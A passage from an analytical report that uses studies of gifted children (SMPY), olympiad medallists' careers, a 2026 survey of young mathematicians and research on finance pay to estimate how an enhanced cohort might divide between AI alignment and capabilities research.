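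The 60 managers and administrators could work in almost any field. Kell and colleagues list 15 of the cohort's corporate job titles, including chief executive of an antibody-engineering firm and technology chief of a computer-security consultancy. Five of the 15 people worked in banking, investment or other financial services, and another member of the cohort traded in financial markets. If the same share of all 60 managers worked in finance, that would be 20 people, or 8% of the 251, about as many as practised medicine. This estimate is loose because the researchers may have listed the more impressive titles.

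Job categories this broad also make it hard to predict who would work on alignment. Someone who trains language models and someone who tests them for deception could both appear as software engineers, and the heads of both teams as managers. The chart is more useful for estimating how many people had the right background for either kind of work. About a third, 84 of the 251, worked in computing, engineering or mathematics or taught a STEM subject at a university. If an enhanced cohort chose jobs in the same proportions, roughly a third would be in occupations that both alignment and capabilities teams recruit from. The doctors and lawyers would not affect the break-even ratio between the two fields.

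Their output was also very unequal, which a count of people doesn't show. Of the 31 people who reported research funding, seven had each received more than $1 million, and together they accounted for more than three-quarters of the group's total of about $26 million. Three people accounted for nearly 44% of the 687 software contributions, and one composer or producer accounted for 500 of the 872 musical productions. If enhanced researchers' output were equally uneven, the choices of a few people could matter more to alignment than the percentage of the cohort who entered the field.

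Another talent search helps show whether SMPY's participants are unusual. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) reports on 259 equally gifted children from a programme at Duke University. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 4.3% had tenure at research-intensive universities and 9% held patents, compared with 44%, 7.5% and 15% of SMPY's participants. The differences in doctorates and tenure are small enough to be due to chance. However, 39% of the Duke group had published peer-reviewed work, against 24% of SMPY's. In both samples, profoundly gifted people earned doctorates at around 20 times the national rate, but most did not become professors.

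### Careers at 50

The later survey covered a slightly different set of people from the same cohort. About 53% of them had doctorates, and 11% (36 people) were tenured at research-intensive universities. The table compares them with the doctoral students and with the top 1% cohort, which SMPY had surveyed about five years earlier.

| | Profoundly gifted men | Profoundly gifted women | STEM doctoral men | STEM doctoral women | Top 1% men | Top 1% women |
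|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 263 | 71 | 270 | 255 | 707 | 452 |
| Doctorate | 51% | 60% | 79% | 81% | 33% | 25% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 10% | 13% | 16% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| Top executive at a Fortune 500 company | 3% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1% | under 1% |
| At least one STEM publication | 28% | 8% | 76% | 73% | 11% | 4% |
| At least one patent | 19% | 6% | 39% | 30% | 7% | 3% |
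| Median income | $170,000 | $101,000 | $150,000 | $105,000 | $140,000 | $80,000 |
| Median income, full-time workers | $176,000 | $148,000 | $150,000 | $125,000 | $150,000 | $101,000 |

SMPY's researchers also counted posts they considered as distinguished as a professorship at a research university, including senior posts in medicine and government, top executive jobs at Fortune 500 companies and positions as lawyers at major firms. About 20% of the profoundly gifted cohort held a professorship or one of these posts, compared with 13% of men and 7% of women in the top 1%.

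Some of these percentages describe very few people. The 13% of profoundly gifted women with tenure at research universities represents nine of 71, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 22%. All eight Fortune 500 executives were men, but at the men's rate only about two of the 71 women would have reached that level.

The doctoral students are the most useful comparison for predicting what an enhanced cohort would choose. They had lower test scores than the profoundly gifted, but about 74% of them had published in a STEM field, compared with 24% of the profoundly gifted. They had been interested in science since school and were already training for it when SMPY identified them. For getting more people into a particular technical field, it is far more useful to know that someone has chosen it by 25 than that they were in the top 1 in 10,000 at 12. Exceptional people would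 not be more likely to choose alignment just because a few of them could do more for it than many ordinary recruits.

The income figures don't suggest that the cohort as a whole put money first. The median profoundly gifted man earned about $170,000, roughly three times the American male median of $56,000, but a successful surgeon or banker of the same age could earn far more. Among full-time workers, the income difference between profoundly gifted men and women was small enough to be due to chance.

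SMPY's earlier report on income, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014), apparently contained an error. It described 1,650 people from the two older cohorts. The statistician Andrew Gelman, a member of one of those cohorts, questioned two of its findings in a 2015 blog post of the same title. He doubted a chart that put the top 1% of married men in his cohort at only about $400,000, since the group supposedly included many doctors and chief executives. The current version of the paper refers to the top tenth instead, which is much more plausible. Gelman was also surprised that about 15% of his cohort were listed as "chief executives", and wondered whether the category included people who ran their own small businesses.

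### Why they choose different fields

Psychologists have tried to predict careers from childhood ability for more than a century. In 1921 Lewis Terman began a study of 1,528 American children with IQs in about the top 1%. Each child had a single score for general ability. According to Lubinski and Benbow's *Intellectual Precocity*, Terman believed after three decades that high general intelligence was necessary for great achievement in most fields. But he thought the tests did not "enable us to predict what direction the achievement will take", because the direction depended on special aptitudes and interests.

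In SMPY, overall ability predicts achievement even within the top 1%. Lubinski and Benbow divided 2,329 participants into quarters by their SAT scores at 13 and looked at five outcomes more than 25 years later, including doctorates, patents and high incomes. The odds of each outcome were between 2.3 and 5 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom. Higher ability therefore leads more people into research, but the increase is spread across many subjects, from engineering to literary and academic work in the humanities.

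*Ability tilt*, the difference between a person's mathematical and verbal ability, better predicts which subject a profoundly gifted person will choose. For example, one girl might score 740 in mathematics and 480 in verbal reasoning on the SAT at age 12, while another scores 560 in mathematics and 660 in verbal reasoning. Both are profoundly gifted. On SMPY's evidence, the first is more likely to become an engineer and the second a writer or historian, although either could probably manage the other's career.

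Large tilts are common among the profoundly gifted because SMPY required an extreme score in only one ability. Kell and Lubinski explain that if the correlation between mathematical and verbal ability is 0.75, a person four standard deviations above average in verbal ability will on average be three (0.75 × 4) standard deviations above average in mathematics, which is much less rare. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 7% of people with that verbal score would do as well in mathematics.

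In the profoundly gifted cohort, people with degrees and jobs in the humanities had mostly scored relatively higher in verbal reasoning, and those in STEM relatively higher in mathematics. Lawyers were in between. Kell and colleagues point out that 94% of the cohort were in the top 1% even for their weaker ability, so a lack of ability kept few of them out of either area. The SAT's maximum score of 800 probably hid some of the difference. The 21 people who earned advanced degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 in mathematics before age 13, and a harder test might have separated them further from everyone else.

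But tilt leaves most of the choice unexplained. Lubinski and Benbow describe a follow-up of 563 children from the late 1970s, 160 of whom had published research or held a patent by 48. The researchers sorted their work into four areas: arts and social sciences, biology and medicine, STEM, and patents. Mathematical and verbal scores at 13 explained 10.5% of the variation in the area a person worked in. Adding a test of spatial ability, such as imagining a shape from another angle, raised this to 18%. That is a lot for tests taken 35 years earlier, but a forecaster who knew all three scores would still be wrong about many people. The areas are also so broad that alignment and capabilities research would both fall under STEM.

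#### Interests and the theory of work adjustment

The *theory of work adjustment* treats a career as two matches between a person and a job. The first is between the person's abilities and what the work requires, which determines how well they perform. The second is between their interests and what the job rewards, which determines how satisfied they are. People usually stay when both matches are good. When only one is good, they tend to leave because they dislike the work or lose the job because they perform badly.

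A profoundly gifted mathematician who becomes a tax lawyer might master tax law within a year and win every case, so the first match is excellent. If she misses proving things and doesn't care about clients, the second match is poor, and the theory predicts that she will look for another job. Kell and Lubinski say it helps to ask what people do best and like most, because someone this able could do many jobs competently and would probably find several tolerable.

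Psychologists commonly divide interests into six types:

- *realistic*, an interest in machines, tools and the outdoors;
- *investigative*, an interest in science and theory;
- *artistic*, an interest in writing and other creative work;
- *social*, an interest in helping professions such as teaching and nursing;
- *enterprising*, an interest in leadership and business;
- *conventional*, an interest in orderly work with clear rules.

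Interests are weakly related to abilities. Among gifted adolescents, spatial ability correlates at about 0.25 with interest in working with things and about −0.25 with interest in working with people. Kell and Lubinski show that even weak correlations matter at the extremes. A group two standard deviations above average in spatial ability would be about half a standard deviation above average in interest in things and half a standard deviation below average in interest in people. For a group four standard deviations above average, both differences would be twice as large.

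A low score for social interests does not mean someone is selfish. A programmer may hate the idea of teaching a class and still give a tenth of her income to charity. These correlations do not show that mathematical people care less about whether AI harms anyone.

Childhood interests and values can remain informative for decades. SMPY gave some 13-year-olds the Study of Values, a questionnaire that measures preferences for six kinds of value: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious (Medical Xpress, 2019). Researchers combined the answers with SAT scores in two formulas, one for a mathematical and scientific pattern and one for a verbal and humanistic pattern. They chose the weights that best predicted which subjects participants had degrees in at 23.

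*Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) then used the same formulas to study careers around age 50. About 12% of the 677 people had become eminent by the researchers' criteria, for example as full professors at research universities, Fortune 500 executives or award-winning journalists. On average, the eminent scientists scored differently on the formulas from the eminent people in the humanities, and both groups differed from those in fields such as law and business. This is good evidence that some of what steers people towards science is already present at 13, but weaker evidence about any individual, because the groups overlapped and only about 80 people were eminent.

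Lubinski and Benbow summarise a study by Kira McCabe and others of the doctoral students, all of whom had chosen STEM. The study compared those who had become leaders in STEM by 50 with the rest. As students, the future leaders had been more interested in STEM and less interested in other subjects, and they had spent more time on their work. Their self-descriptions also scored higher for self-confidence, dominance and creativity. If enhanced scientists resembled them, the most successful might be hard to recruit to a new subject in mid-career. People hoping to interest them in alignment would do better to reach them while they were still students.

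According to the theory of work adjustment, the choice between alignment and capabilities would depend mainly on how well each field matched a person's interests and values. Both fields need strong mathematics and programming, so ability tilt would not favour one over the other. People would choose alignment if they found its problems more interesting or cared more about its purpose. The theory also gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's worry that capabilities research offers clever people quicker rewards. SMPY has never asked its participants to compare two such similar fields, so it cannot show how strong the effect would be.

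#### Differences between men and women

Tilt and interests also help explain why men and women in the profoundly gifted cohort worked in different fields. As children, the men who answered the survey at 50 had averaged 715 in mathematics and 529 in verbal reasoning. The women had averaged 639 and 588, a much more even profile. About 28% of the men and 8% of the women had published in STEM, while 7% of the men and 21% of the women had published in biology, medicine and related sciences.

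Among the doctoral students, men and women had similar scores and interests, and almost equal shares had published in STEM. SMPY's researchers conclude that differences in talents and preferences explain part of the gap in the gifted cohorts, although they accept that bias also plays a role. The data cannot fully separate the two, because a girl who is discouraged from physics at 11 may report less interest in it at 13.

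An enhanced cohort would presumably be about half female, but 79% of the profoundly gifted people in the survey were men. If each sex published and patented at the rate it did in SMPY's cohort, about 18% of an evenly balanced group would publish in STEM instead of 24%, and 12% would have patents instead of 16%. Both drops would be smaller if girls now get more encouragement in technical subjects than they did around 1980.

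### What they say they value

At 50, SMPY participants reported how important various things were to them at work and in life. Men gave more weight than women to earning a high income, having an impact and taking risks. Women gave more weight to part-time work, their communities and time for close relationships. Men and women did not differ significantly in how much they wanted to improve the human condition.

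To predict who would choose alignment, we need to know whether these people care more about improving the human condition than about a high income. We can't tell from SMPY's charts, because they show only the differences between men and women. There would be no difference if both groups cared deeply or if neither cared at all. Gelman had the same complaint about the survey of the older cohorts. One item asked whether society should invest in the participant's ideas because they were more important than other people's. Men agreed more than women, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but Gelman wanted to know how many people of either sex agreed.

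When SMPY asked participants to describe in their own words what made their lives worth living, 68% of the profoundly gifted men and 75% of the women mentioned family, while 18% and 25% mentioned work. Researchers sorted the answers into work, family, both, or other, so the published results do not show how many people mentioned helping others. The answers suggest that salary and the importance of the work would not be the only considerations when they chose a job. An alignment group that required people to move to another city might lose someone who wanted to stay near ageing parents.

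The profoundly gifted were not unusually reluctant to work long hours. Over the previous 15 years, the men had averaged 48 hours a week on their careers and the women 44. But about a quarter of the women and fewer than a tenth of the men would not want to work 40 hours a week even in an ideal job.

One part of the survey measured behaviour. Participants who completed it could keep a $20 Amazon gift card or donate the money to a scholarship fund that helps talented teenagers from poorer families attend summer courses at Vanderbilt. About 70% donated it. This is slight evidence of altruism, but donating $20 is very different from giving up several hundred thousand dollars a year to protect strangers from a disputed risk. For a man on the median income who worked 48 hours a week, $20 was less than 20 minutes' pay. The scholarships also helped children much like the participants had been, through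 programmes that many of them probably remembered fondly.

### A generation that chose before modern AI

The profoundly gifted cohort was born around 1970, and most of its members chose a university subject around 1990. AI was then a small academic field with hardly any jobs in alignment research, so their careers reflect the choices available at the time. Gelman thought the large numbers in law, medicine and finance might be specific to his generation. Law and medicine had been "natural fields" for children who were good at tests, even if neither had much to do with mathematics. A similar child today might think of AI first.

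The number of people in computing is a sign of how quickly career choices can change. At age 38, in about 2008, 45 of the 251 people with known occupations worked in computing, more than three times as many as in law. Many of the companies that employed programmers by then had not existed when these people were born. An enhanced cohort might move into AI in the same way, but SMPY's records do not show to what extent people chose computing for the money, the problems or the many jobs available.

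Education may also have affected their choices. Stanley set up SMPY to help gifted children as well as to study them, and many participants skipped grades or took advanced courses early. Lubinski and Benbow report that those who received more acceleration later produced more STEM publications and other creative work than equally able people who received less. But nobody assigned the courses at random, and children who already loved science may have asked for them. If part of the effect is real, early teaching could influence which problems enhanced children take up. Learning about alignment at school could lead more of them to work on it, while a first exposure to AI through a competition to build the most powerful model could lead more of them to work on capabilities.

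The sample is narrow in other ways. About 75% of the profoundly gifted participants were White and 19% were Asian, and all came through American talent searches, which relied on schools and parents to put children forward. People with the same abilities might end up in a different mix of careers in a country that has fewer private employers or pays its scientists better.

Checking whether any of the 334 people surveyed at 50 now work on alignment would not help much, because the field is so small. Even if all of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025 were American, they would be about 1 in 280,000 of the country's 170 million workers. If profoundly gifted people were 100 times as likely as other workers to join the field, the expected number among the 334 would still be only about 0.1. The most likely count would therefore be zero whether they were strongly drawn to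 alignment or had no interest in it.

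## Careers of mathematics olympiad medallists and research mathematicians

SMPY's profoundly gifted participants all came through American talent searches and chose their careers before today's AI companies existed. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school pupils, provides a more recent and more international sample, since it has new medallists every year and more than 100 countries have taken part. It also tests mathematical problem-solving, which AI research uses heavily.

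Each country sends up to six pupils to the International Mathematical Olympiad, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. They attempt six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Slightly fewer than half of the participants win a gold, silver or bronze medal.

The United States has about 4 million people in each year of age. About 400 of them are in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics, but only six can be on the olympiad team. Besides ability, pupils need years of practice and a liking for contest problems, so an equally able teenager who would rather write novels never enters. Medallists are therefore more like SMPY's doctoral students, who had already chosen science, than like its 12-year-olds. Estimates based on their careers probably overstate how many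 people of similar ability would go into technical work. Medallists are also overwhelmingly male, and only 10% of the participants in 2018 were women.

### What olympiad scores predict

In *Invisible Geniuses*, the economists Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied how olympiad scores relate to later careers, using all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. They looked up each name in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of doctorates, and in MathSciNet, which records mathematical publications and citations. They also noted who had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, or had the honour of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians. They searched the internet by hand to find out where each of the 2,272 medallists worked.

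About 22% of the participants had earned a doctorate in mathematics, a third of them at one of the ten highest-ranked departments. Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point scored was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems best predicted these outcomes.

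The differences were larger for exceptional achievements. Agarwal and Gaule found that gold medallists with mathematics doctorates were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the top ten departments overall. That ratio depends on very few people, since only about nine of the 4,710 participants (0.2%) won one. But gold medallists were also much more likely to speak at the congress, which about 47 participants had done. If alignment research resembles mathematics in this respect, the result supports Benson-Tilsen's view that a few exceptional recruits could matter more than many ordinary ones.

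The search for medallists' jobs is more relevant to what able people choose. Each extra point a medallist scored at the olympiad was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of working in university mathematics, while the chance of having a visible job in industry hardly changed. So there is no sign that the highest scorers in this generation left for industry more often than those just below them. However, the highest scorers may have loved mathematics more, and Agarwal and Gaule could not find every medallist.

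#### Differences between countries

Olympiad participants with the same score had different careers depending on where they came from. Those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from high-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule report that participants from low-income countries also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. These figures are differences in logarithms, which overstate large gaps. The actual percentage differences are about 29% and 43%.

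The table shows where medallists worked. The figures for other country groups are the average for high-income countries plus each group's estimated difference from it, so the table compares people with equal scores. The last column is the remainder.

| Country's income in 2000 | University mathematics | Other university work | Industry | No job found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 26% | 11% | 19% | 45% |
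| Upper middle | 26% | 19% | 12% | 43% |
| Lower middle | 21% | 10% | 14% | 54% |
| Low | 15% | 10% | 23% | 53% |

Medallists from low-income countries were clearly less likely to be in university mathematics. They may have been slightly more likely to work in industry, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest group in every row is medallists whose jobs the search did not find. If all of those from high-income countries worked in industry, industry's share for that group of countries would be 63% instead of 19%.

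Agarwal and Gaule suggest several explanations for the gap. Universities in poorer countries tend to be worse, and a graduate with little money may need a well-paid job immediately. The same score might also reflect less interest in mathematics, if pupils there enter the contest mainly to get into a good university, or less ability, if they train harder for it. The data cannot separate these explanations.

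*Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, a study of 2,785 medallists from 1986 to 2005, found large differences in career paths even between neighbouring countries with similar incomes. For example, medallists from some countries were much more likely to study abroad. Roughly half of the medallists ended up working outside their home country.

An enhanced cohort's choices would probably also depend on where its members grew up. People in a country with no alignment groups and few good universities would have to emigrate to work on alignment, and some would take a local job instead. But medallists emigrate so often that a few employers in one or two countries could recruit from most of the world.

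### Where gold medallists have gone since the 1990s

*Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, a five-part series on the xquant blog, tries to trace more recent gold medallists. The blogger, who works in finance, and some friends looked for each medallist's university and employer in public profiles, then plotted the results beside an older dataset. Most of the medallists had gone into academia, technology or finance.

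The tally is informal and depends on who is easy to find. It includes more people from Eastern Europe than the older dataset did, and fewer from Japan and Korea. It probably also misses many people in finance. A few medallists have joined Renaissance Technologies, a very successful and secretive hedge fund, and the author reports that they more or less disappear from the internet once they do. Professors are easier to find because they usually have a web page and a list of publications.

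In the late 1990s, between 75% and 95% of each year's traced gold medallists started a PhD. By the early 2010s the range had fallen to between 60% and 80%, a decline the xquant author puts at about one percentage point a year. The author's best guess is that jobs in technology and finance have improved, although PhD places may also have become more competitive. Medallists who had been undergraduates in the United States were as likely to take a PhD as the others, so the data did not support the theory that medallists once used a PhD to get to the United States and now go there as undergraduates.

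Some of the fall could come from the way the author found people. Suppose that 60 of every 100 gold medallists take a PhD and that a search finds all of them. If it finds only 10 of the other 40, the PhD share appears to be 86%. If it finds 30 of them, the share appears to be 67%, even though the true share is still 60%. People who left university around 2015 are more likely to have a professional profile online than people who left around 2000, so this effect would exaggerate the decline, though it is hard to say by how much.

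A change in where gold medallists study is more convincing because it is much larger. In 1995 none of them went on to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as undergraduates, and by the end of the period about half did. MIT may have made more offers to medallists, or more of them may have applied or accepted. An employer who wants to meet gold medallists can now find a large share of them on one campus.

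Trading firms already try to reach young mathematicians through olympiads. One reader of the blog, who had competed in three olympiads, owned eight T-shirts from Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors such contests, as do its competitors. The reader said that many friends were seriously considering the work because it sounded interesting and paid extremely well. In South Korea, where many medallists used to become doctors, a contact told the blogger that people were only just starting to hear about quantitative finance as a career for mathematicians. If so, some of those doctors had never considered finance. Some medallists may likewise never consider alignment research, which is a much smaller field and advertises far less.

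Some medallists have wanted something other than money or prestige. Zhiyu Liu, who got full marks at the IMO, turned down a scholarship to MIT and spent 12 years as a Buddhist monk, explaining that mathematics could not save people's hearts and minds. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, refused both a Fields Medal and a $1 million prize. People with extreme mathematical ability can therefore have very unusual values, but two famous cases don't show how common such values are.

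### Medallists at AI companies

In July 2025, the fourth part of *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up* noted that OpenAI was among the four largest employers of the medallists it tallied. OpenAI was by far the youngest of the four. It was founded in 2015, so medallists from the 1990s could not have planned to work there.

Deedy Das, a venture capitalist at Menlo Ventures, has since used AI agents to make a larger tally, covering about 18,000 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics, informatics and physics over 25 years. Das traced about half of them. According to a summary on Sina, 38 worked at OpenAI, making it the fifth-largest employer in the tally. Another 15 worked at Anthropic and eight at Cognition, a start-up that makes coding agents. The xquant author considers Das's tally better than the blog's own in almost every way.

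The 53 people at OpenAI and Anthropic are about 0.6% of the roughly 9,000 Das traced. A company can be near the top of the list with only a few dozen medallists because they are spread over so many employers.

The tally also records where people work but not what they do there, so the ratio of alignment recruits to capabilities recruits cannot be calculated from it. If all 53 work on one or the other, and five of them work on alignment, the ratio is about one to ten, which is better than the illustrative break-even ratio of one to 50. If only one works on alignment, the ratio is one to 52, just short of break-even. With numbers this small, misclassifying one person could reverse the conclusion.

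### Mathematicians who have moved

Individual cases give more detail about the work. They fall into several groups, and some people do not fit neatly into any of them.

**Capabilities research.** Alex Wei, who won gold at the informatics olympiad, led the OpenAI project whose model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Three former IMO medallists graded the model's proofs. Other medallists have done more routine capabilities work. AI companies have advertised for people with olympiad experience to write solutions to hard problems for use as training data. The xquant author found advertisements offering up to $65 an hour and doubted that many gold medallists would want the job, given their other options. This work also helps make models more capable, though someone who does it for a few hours a week may not think of it as a career in AI.

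According to the Chinese technology publisher DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The reported proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff had already used Claude in July 2026 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra.

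Proving a theorem with an existing model does not in itself make the model more capable or safer. But the company could learn how to keep a model working on one problem for weeks, which would help capabilities research. It also gets publicity that attracts customers and recruits. If mathematicians like Alpöge count as capabilities researchers because of these indirect effects, more mathematicians have moved into capabilities research than if they count as mathematicians who changed employer.

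Jacob Tsimerman joined OpenAI's safety division after winning a Fields Medal in July 2026. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor, also works on safety there.

Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May to study how AI affects jobs. That research may be useful to governments, but it does not change how AI systems behave or what they can do. AI companies have also recruited philosophers and public policy experts. Someone who knew only their employers might count all of them as AI researchers.

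Many other moves cannot be classified from public information. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from September 2026, mentions "the mathematicians within OpenAI" but not how they divide their time. The same person might both test a model on open problems, which helps its developers improve it, and use it to prove theorems.

#### Why they move

One attraction is access to better tools. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, along with more than 100 other long-standing open problems. OpenAI's mathematicians could watch this happen while their colleagues at universities were still using weaker public models. Such access may be a better reason to move than the salary for someone who has spent 20 years on one of those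 problems.

DeepTech reported that about 17% of the young mathematicians in a 2026 survey paid $200 a month of their own money for OpenAI's top ChatGPT subscription. Many seemed to buy it to avoid falling behind rather than because they enjoyed using it. If they worked at an AI company, they would get better models for free.

Some mathematicians also doubt that their profession has a future. When Tsimerman announced the move, he said he did not think mathematics as a profession would continue to exist in its present form. Mathematicians with this doubt could turn to capabilities research, safety work or mathematics done with AI, so the doubt does not explain why they would choose one over the others.

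The influence of pay is harder to judge from what people say. AI companies can pay much more than universities, but people starting a new job have good reason to talk about its purpose or the problems they will work on instead of the money, so public statements probably understate how much pay matters. They may also understate personal reasons, such as a partner's job or a wish to live in a particular city.

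### A survey of young mathematicians

Famous mathematicians can usually return to a university if they dislike working at a company. Graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) have less security. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT, collected 268 anonymous responses from people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. They had planned to survey only their own department before writing to it about AI, but the questionnaire spread more widely.

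In a survey reported in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), about 70% of respondents said the probability of their continuing in academic mathematics had gone down "over the last couple of months", while 9% said it had gone up. About 76% thought AI would make it harder for them to get a tenure-track job, which can become permanent, and 7% thought it would make it easier. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated.

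Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and well before Alpöge's proof in November. The same people might give gloomier answers now, or they might have calmed down, since opinions formed during a few dramatic months can change quickly.

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reported that 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8%, or roughly 20 people, had decided to do so. The 70% would include both someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% and someone whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. Participation was also voluntary, and people who were upset about AI had more reason to fill in the questionnaire, but this self-selection is unlikely to account for the whole gap between 70% and 9%.

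Respondents had practical reasons to worry. One compared the $40,000 annual cost of a postdoc with $2,000 of AI use for a professor, and expected universities to notice that AI was cheaper. Nearly 70% feared that funding for mathematics was moving to private AI companies. Some no longer talked freely about unfinished work. One visitor agreed to work on a research group's problem without AI, then a few days later emailed the group's leader a complete AI-written proof.

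The work itself was also becoming less attractive. Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in "proof digestion", turning a machine's proof into something other mathematicians can understand and teach. DeepTech reported that more than half of the respondents said they would rather leave the field if that was all that remained. When asked why they had chosen mathematics, they most often mentioned understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third.

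The theory of work adjustment would predict this reaction. These people are as good at mathematics as they were a year earlier, but the job no longer offers what they liked about it. Alignment could have the same problem. If AI systems do most alignment research, the main job left for exceptionally able people may be checking whether the results are sound, which seems similar to proof digestion. Some would accept duller work because so much depended on it, but others might prefer a field where they could still discover things themselves.

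The answers do not show where people would go if they left. A number theorist who gives up a university career could join a safety team, train models at the same company, trade securities or teach in a school.

### How much weight the cases can bear

Newspapers report when a Fields medallist joins an AI company, but not when thousands of other mathematicians stay in their jobs. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists about 89,000 people who earned doctorates between 1990 and 2010. If 100 of them had moved to AI companies, that would be about 0.1%. Well-known moves show what attracts some very able people, but they can't be used to estimate what share of such people would join AI companies, or how they would divide between alignment and capabilities.

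The tallies and the survey are evidence that career choices can change quickly. OpenAI became one of the top four employers of IMO gold medallists about ten years after its founding, and most of the young mathematicians in the survey became less confident of an academic career within a few months. Today's proportions in academia, technology and finance are therefore a weak guide to what enhanced people would choose around 2050. Some of the main employers at that time may not exist yet, and some of today's professions may have largely disappeared.

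## Whether high pay draws the ablest people out of research

Olympiad medallists have increasingly gone into technology and finance since the 1990s. Both industries pay well, but the medallists might have chosen them for the problems, the prestige or the company of their friends. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of pay, mostly by studying finance, where pay has risen much faster than in other industries since the early 1980s. If high pay reliably attracts the ablest people, a growing share of them should have gone into finance, and an enhanced cohort would probably work for whoever paid the most.

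### Why the ablest might follow the money

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny argue in *The Allocation of Talent* (1991) that the ablest people go where pay rises most steeply with ability, even when society would gain more if they worked elsewhere. The average salary matters less to them because they expect to earn more than that.

Suppose one job pays everyone $150,000 a year, and another pays in proportion to productivity, with the average worker earning $100,000. If people care only about money, those more than one and a half times as productive as the average take the second job, and those less productive than that take the first. The first job loses all the most productive people even though it pays an average worker more. Raising its salary to $200,000 would win back only those up to twice as productive as the average. To keep someone three times as productive, the employer would have to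 pay everyone $300,000.

How steeply pay rises with ability depends partly on the size of the market and on how many people one person's work can reach. Murphy and colleagues think a gifted athlete would rather be the tenth-best tennis player than the best volleyball player, because far more people pay to watch tennis. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, but an inventor can put an idea into a product and sell it to millions. If employers can't tell what one person contributed to a team's work, that person gets little extra for it and may leave for a job such as trading, where results are easier to measure.

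This could hurt alignment, where good work often takes longer to recognise. The theory predicts that if employers paid capabilities researchers by results and alignment researchers by seniority, alignment would first lose its ablest people, whom Benson-Tilsen thinks it needs most.

Murphy and colleagues worried mainly about talented people who get rich by taking wealth from others instead of creating it. They mention the great chemist Lavoisier, who worked mainly as a tax collector, and argue that traders' profits come mostly from less astute traders. But talent can also be divided badly between two useful industries. The second-ablest person in a country might do the most good by leading the weaker industry, yet earn more by joining the ablest person in the stronger one. Similarly, one more researcher would add proportionally more to alignment than to capabilities research, a much larger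 field, but that does not mean alignment would pay more.

Murphy and colleagues' evidence is much weaker than their theory. Among 91 countries, those with 10 percentage points more of their students in engineering grew about half a percentage point a year faster between 1970 and 1985. The association disappeared when the researchers controlled for investment, schooling and similar factors, although a weaker association remained among the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students. The comparison relates engineering enrolment to growth, so it provides little evidence about whether pay led students to choose engineering.

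### What happened when finance pay rose

Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef studied American finance from 1909 to 2006. *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?* (Shu, 2016) reports that they found the pay gap between financiers and engineers with postgraduate degrees grew from less than 5% in 1980 to over 30% by the early 2000s. Finance workers also became better educated relative to other workers, and their jobs became more complex. Philippon and Reshef argued that deregulation in the 1980s increased the industry's need for skill.

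But finance can hire more graduates without hiring abler people. As universities expand, a degree becomes a weaker sign of exceptional ability. Two later studies therefore measured ability with tests people took before starting their careers.

#### French engineers

French engineering schools choose most of their students by rank in a national exam, with more than 80 hours of tests over three weeks. In *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, Célérier and Vallée (2015) sorted the schools into ten groups by selectivity. The École Polytechnique, at the top, took roughly the best 1.5% of candidates. Célérier and Vallée then matched the groups to nearly 200,000 survey responses about engineers' pay between 1983 and 2011.

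Engineers in finance earned about 25% more than similar engineers elsewhere, but the advantage depended heavily on ability. Attending a school one selectivity group higher raised pay by about 6% in finance and 2% in the rest of the economy. By these estimates, working in finance added about 2% to the pay of a graduate from the least selective schools and roughly 40% to 50% to that of an École Polytechnique graduate. The school's name or teaching does not fully explain the pattern. Among graduates of the same school, those who had finished younger, usually a sign of doing well in the exam system, also earned more, and the difference was again larger in finance.

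Finance therefore rewarded talent in the way the theory describes, but only about 2% of the engineers in the survey worked there. The share may have been higher among the ablest, but most engineers evidently either didn't want the jobs that rewarded talent most steeply or couldn't get them.

#### Swedish conscripts

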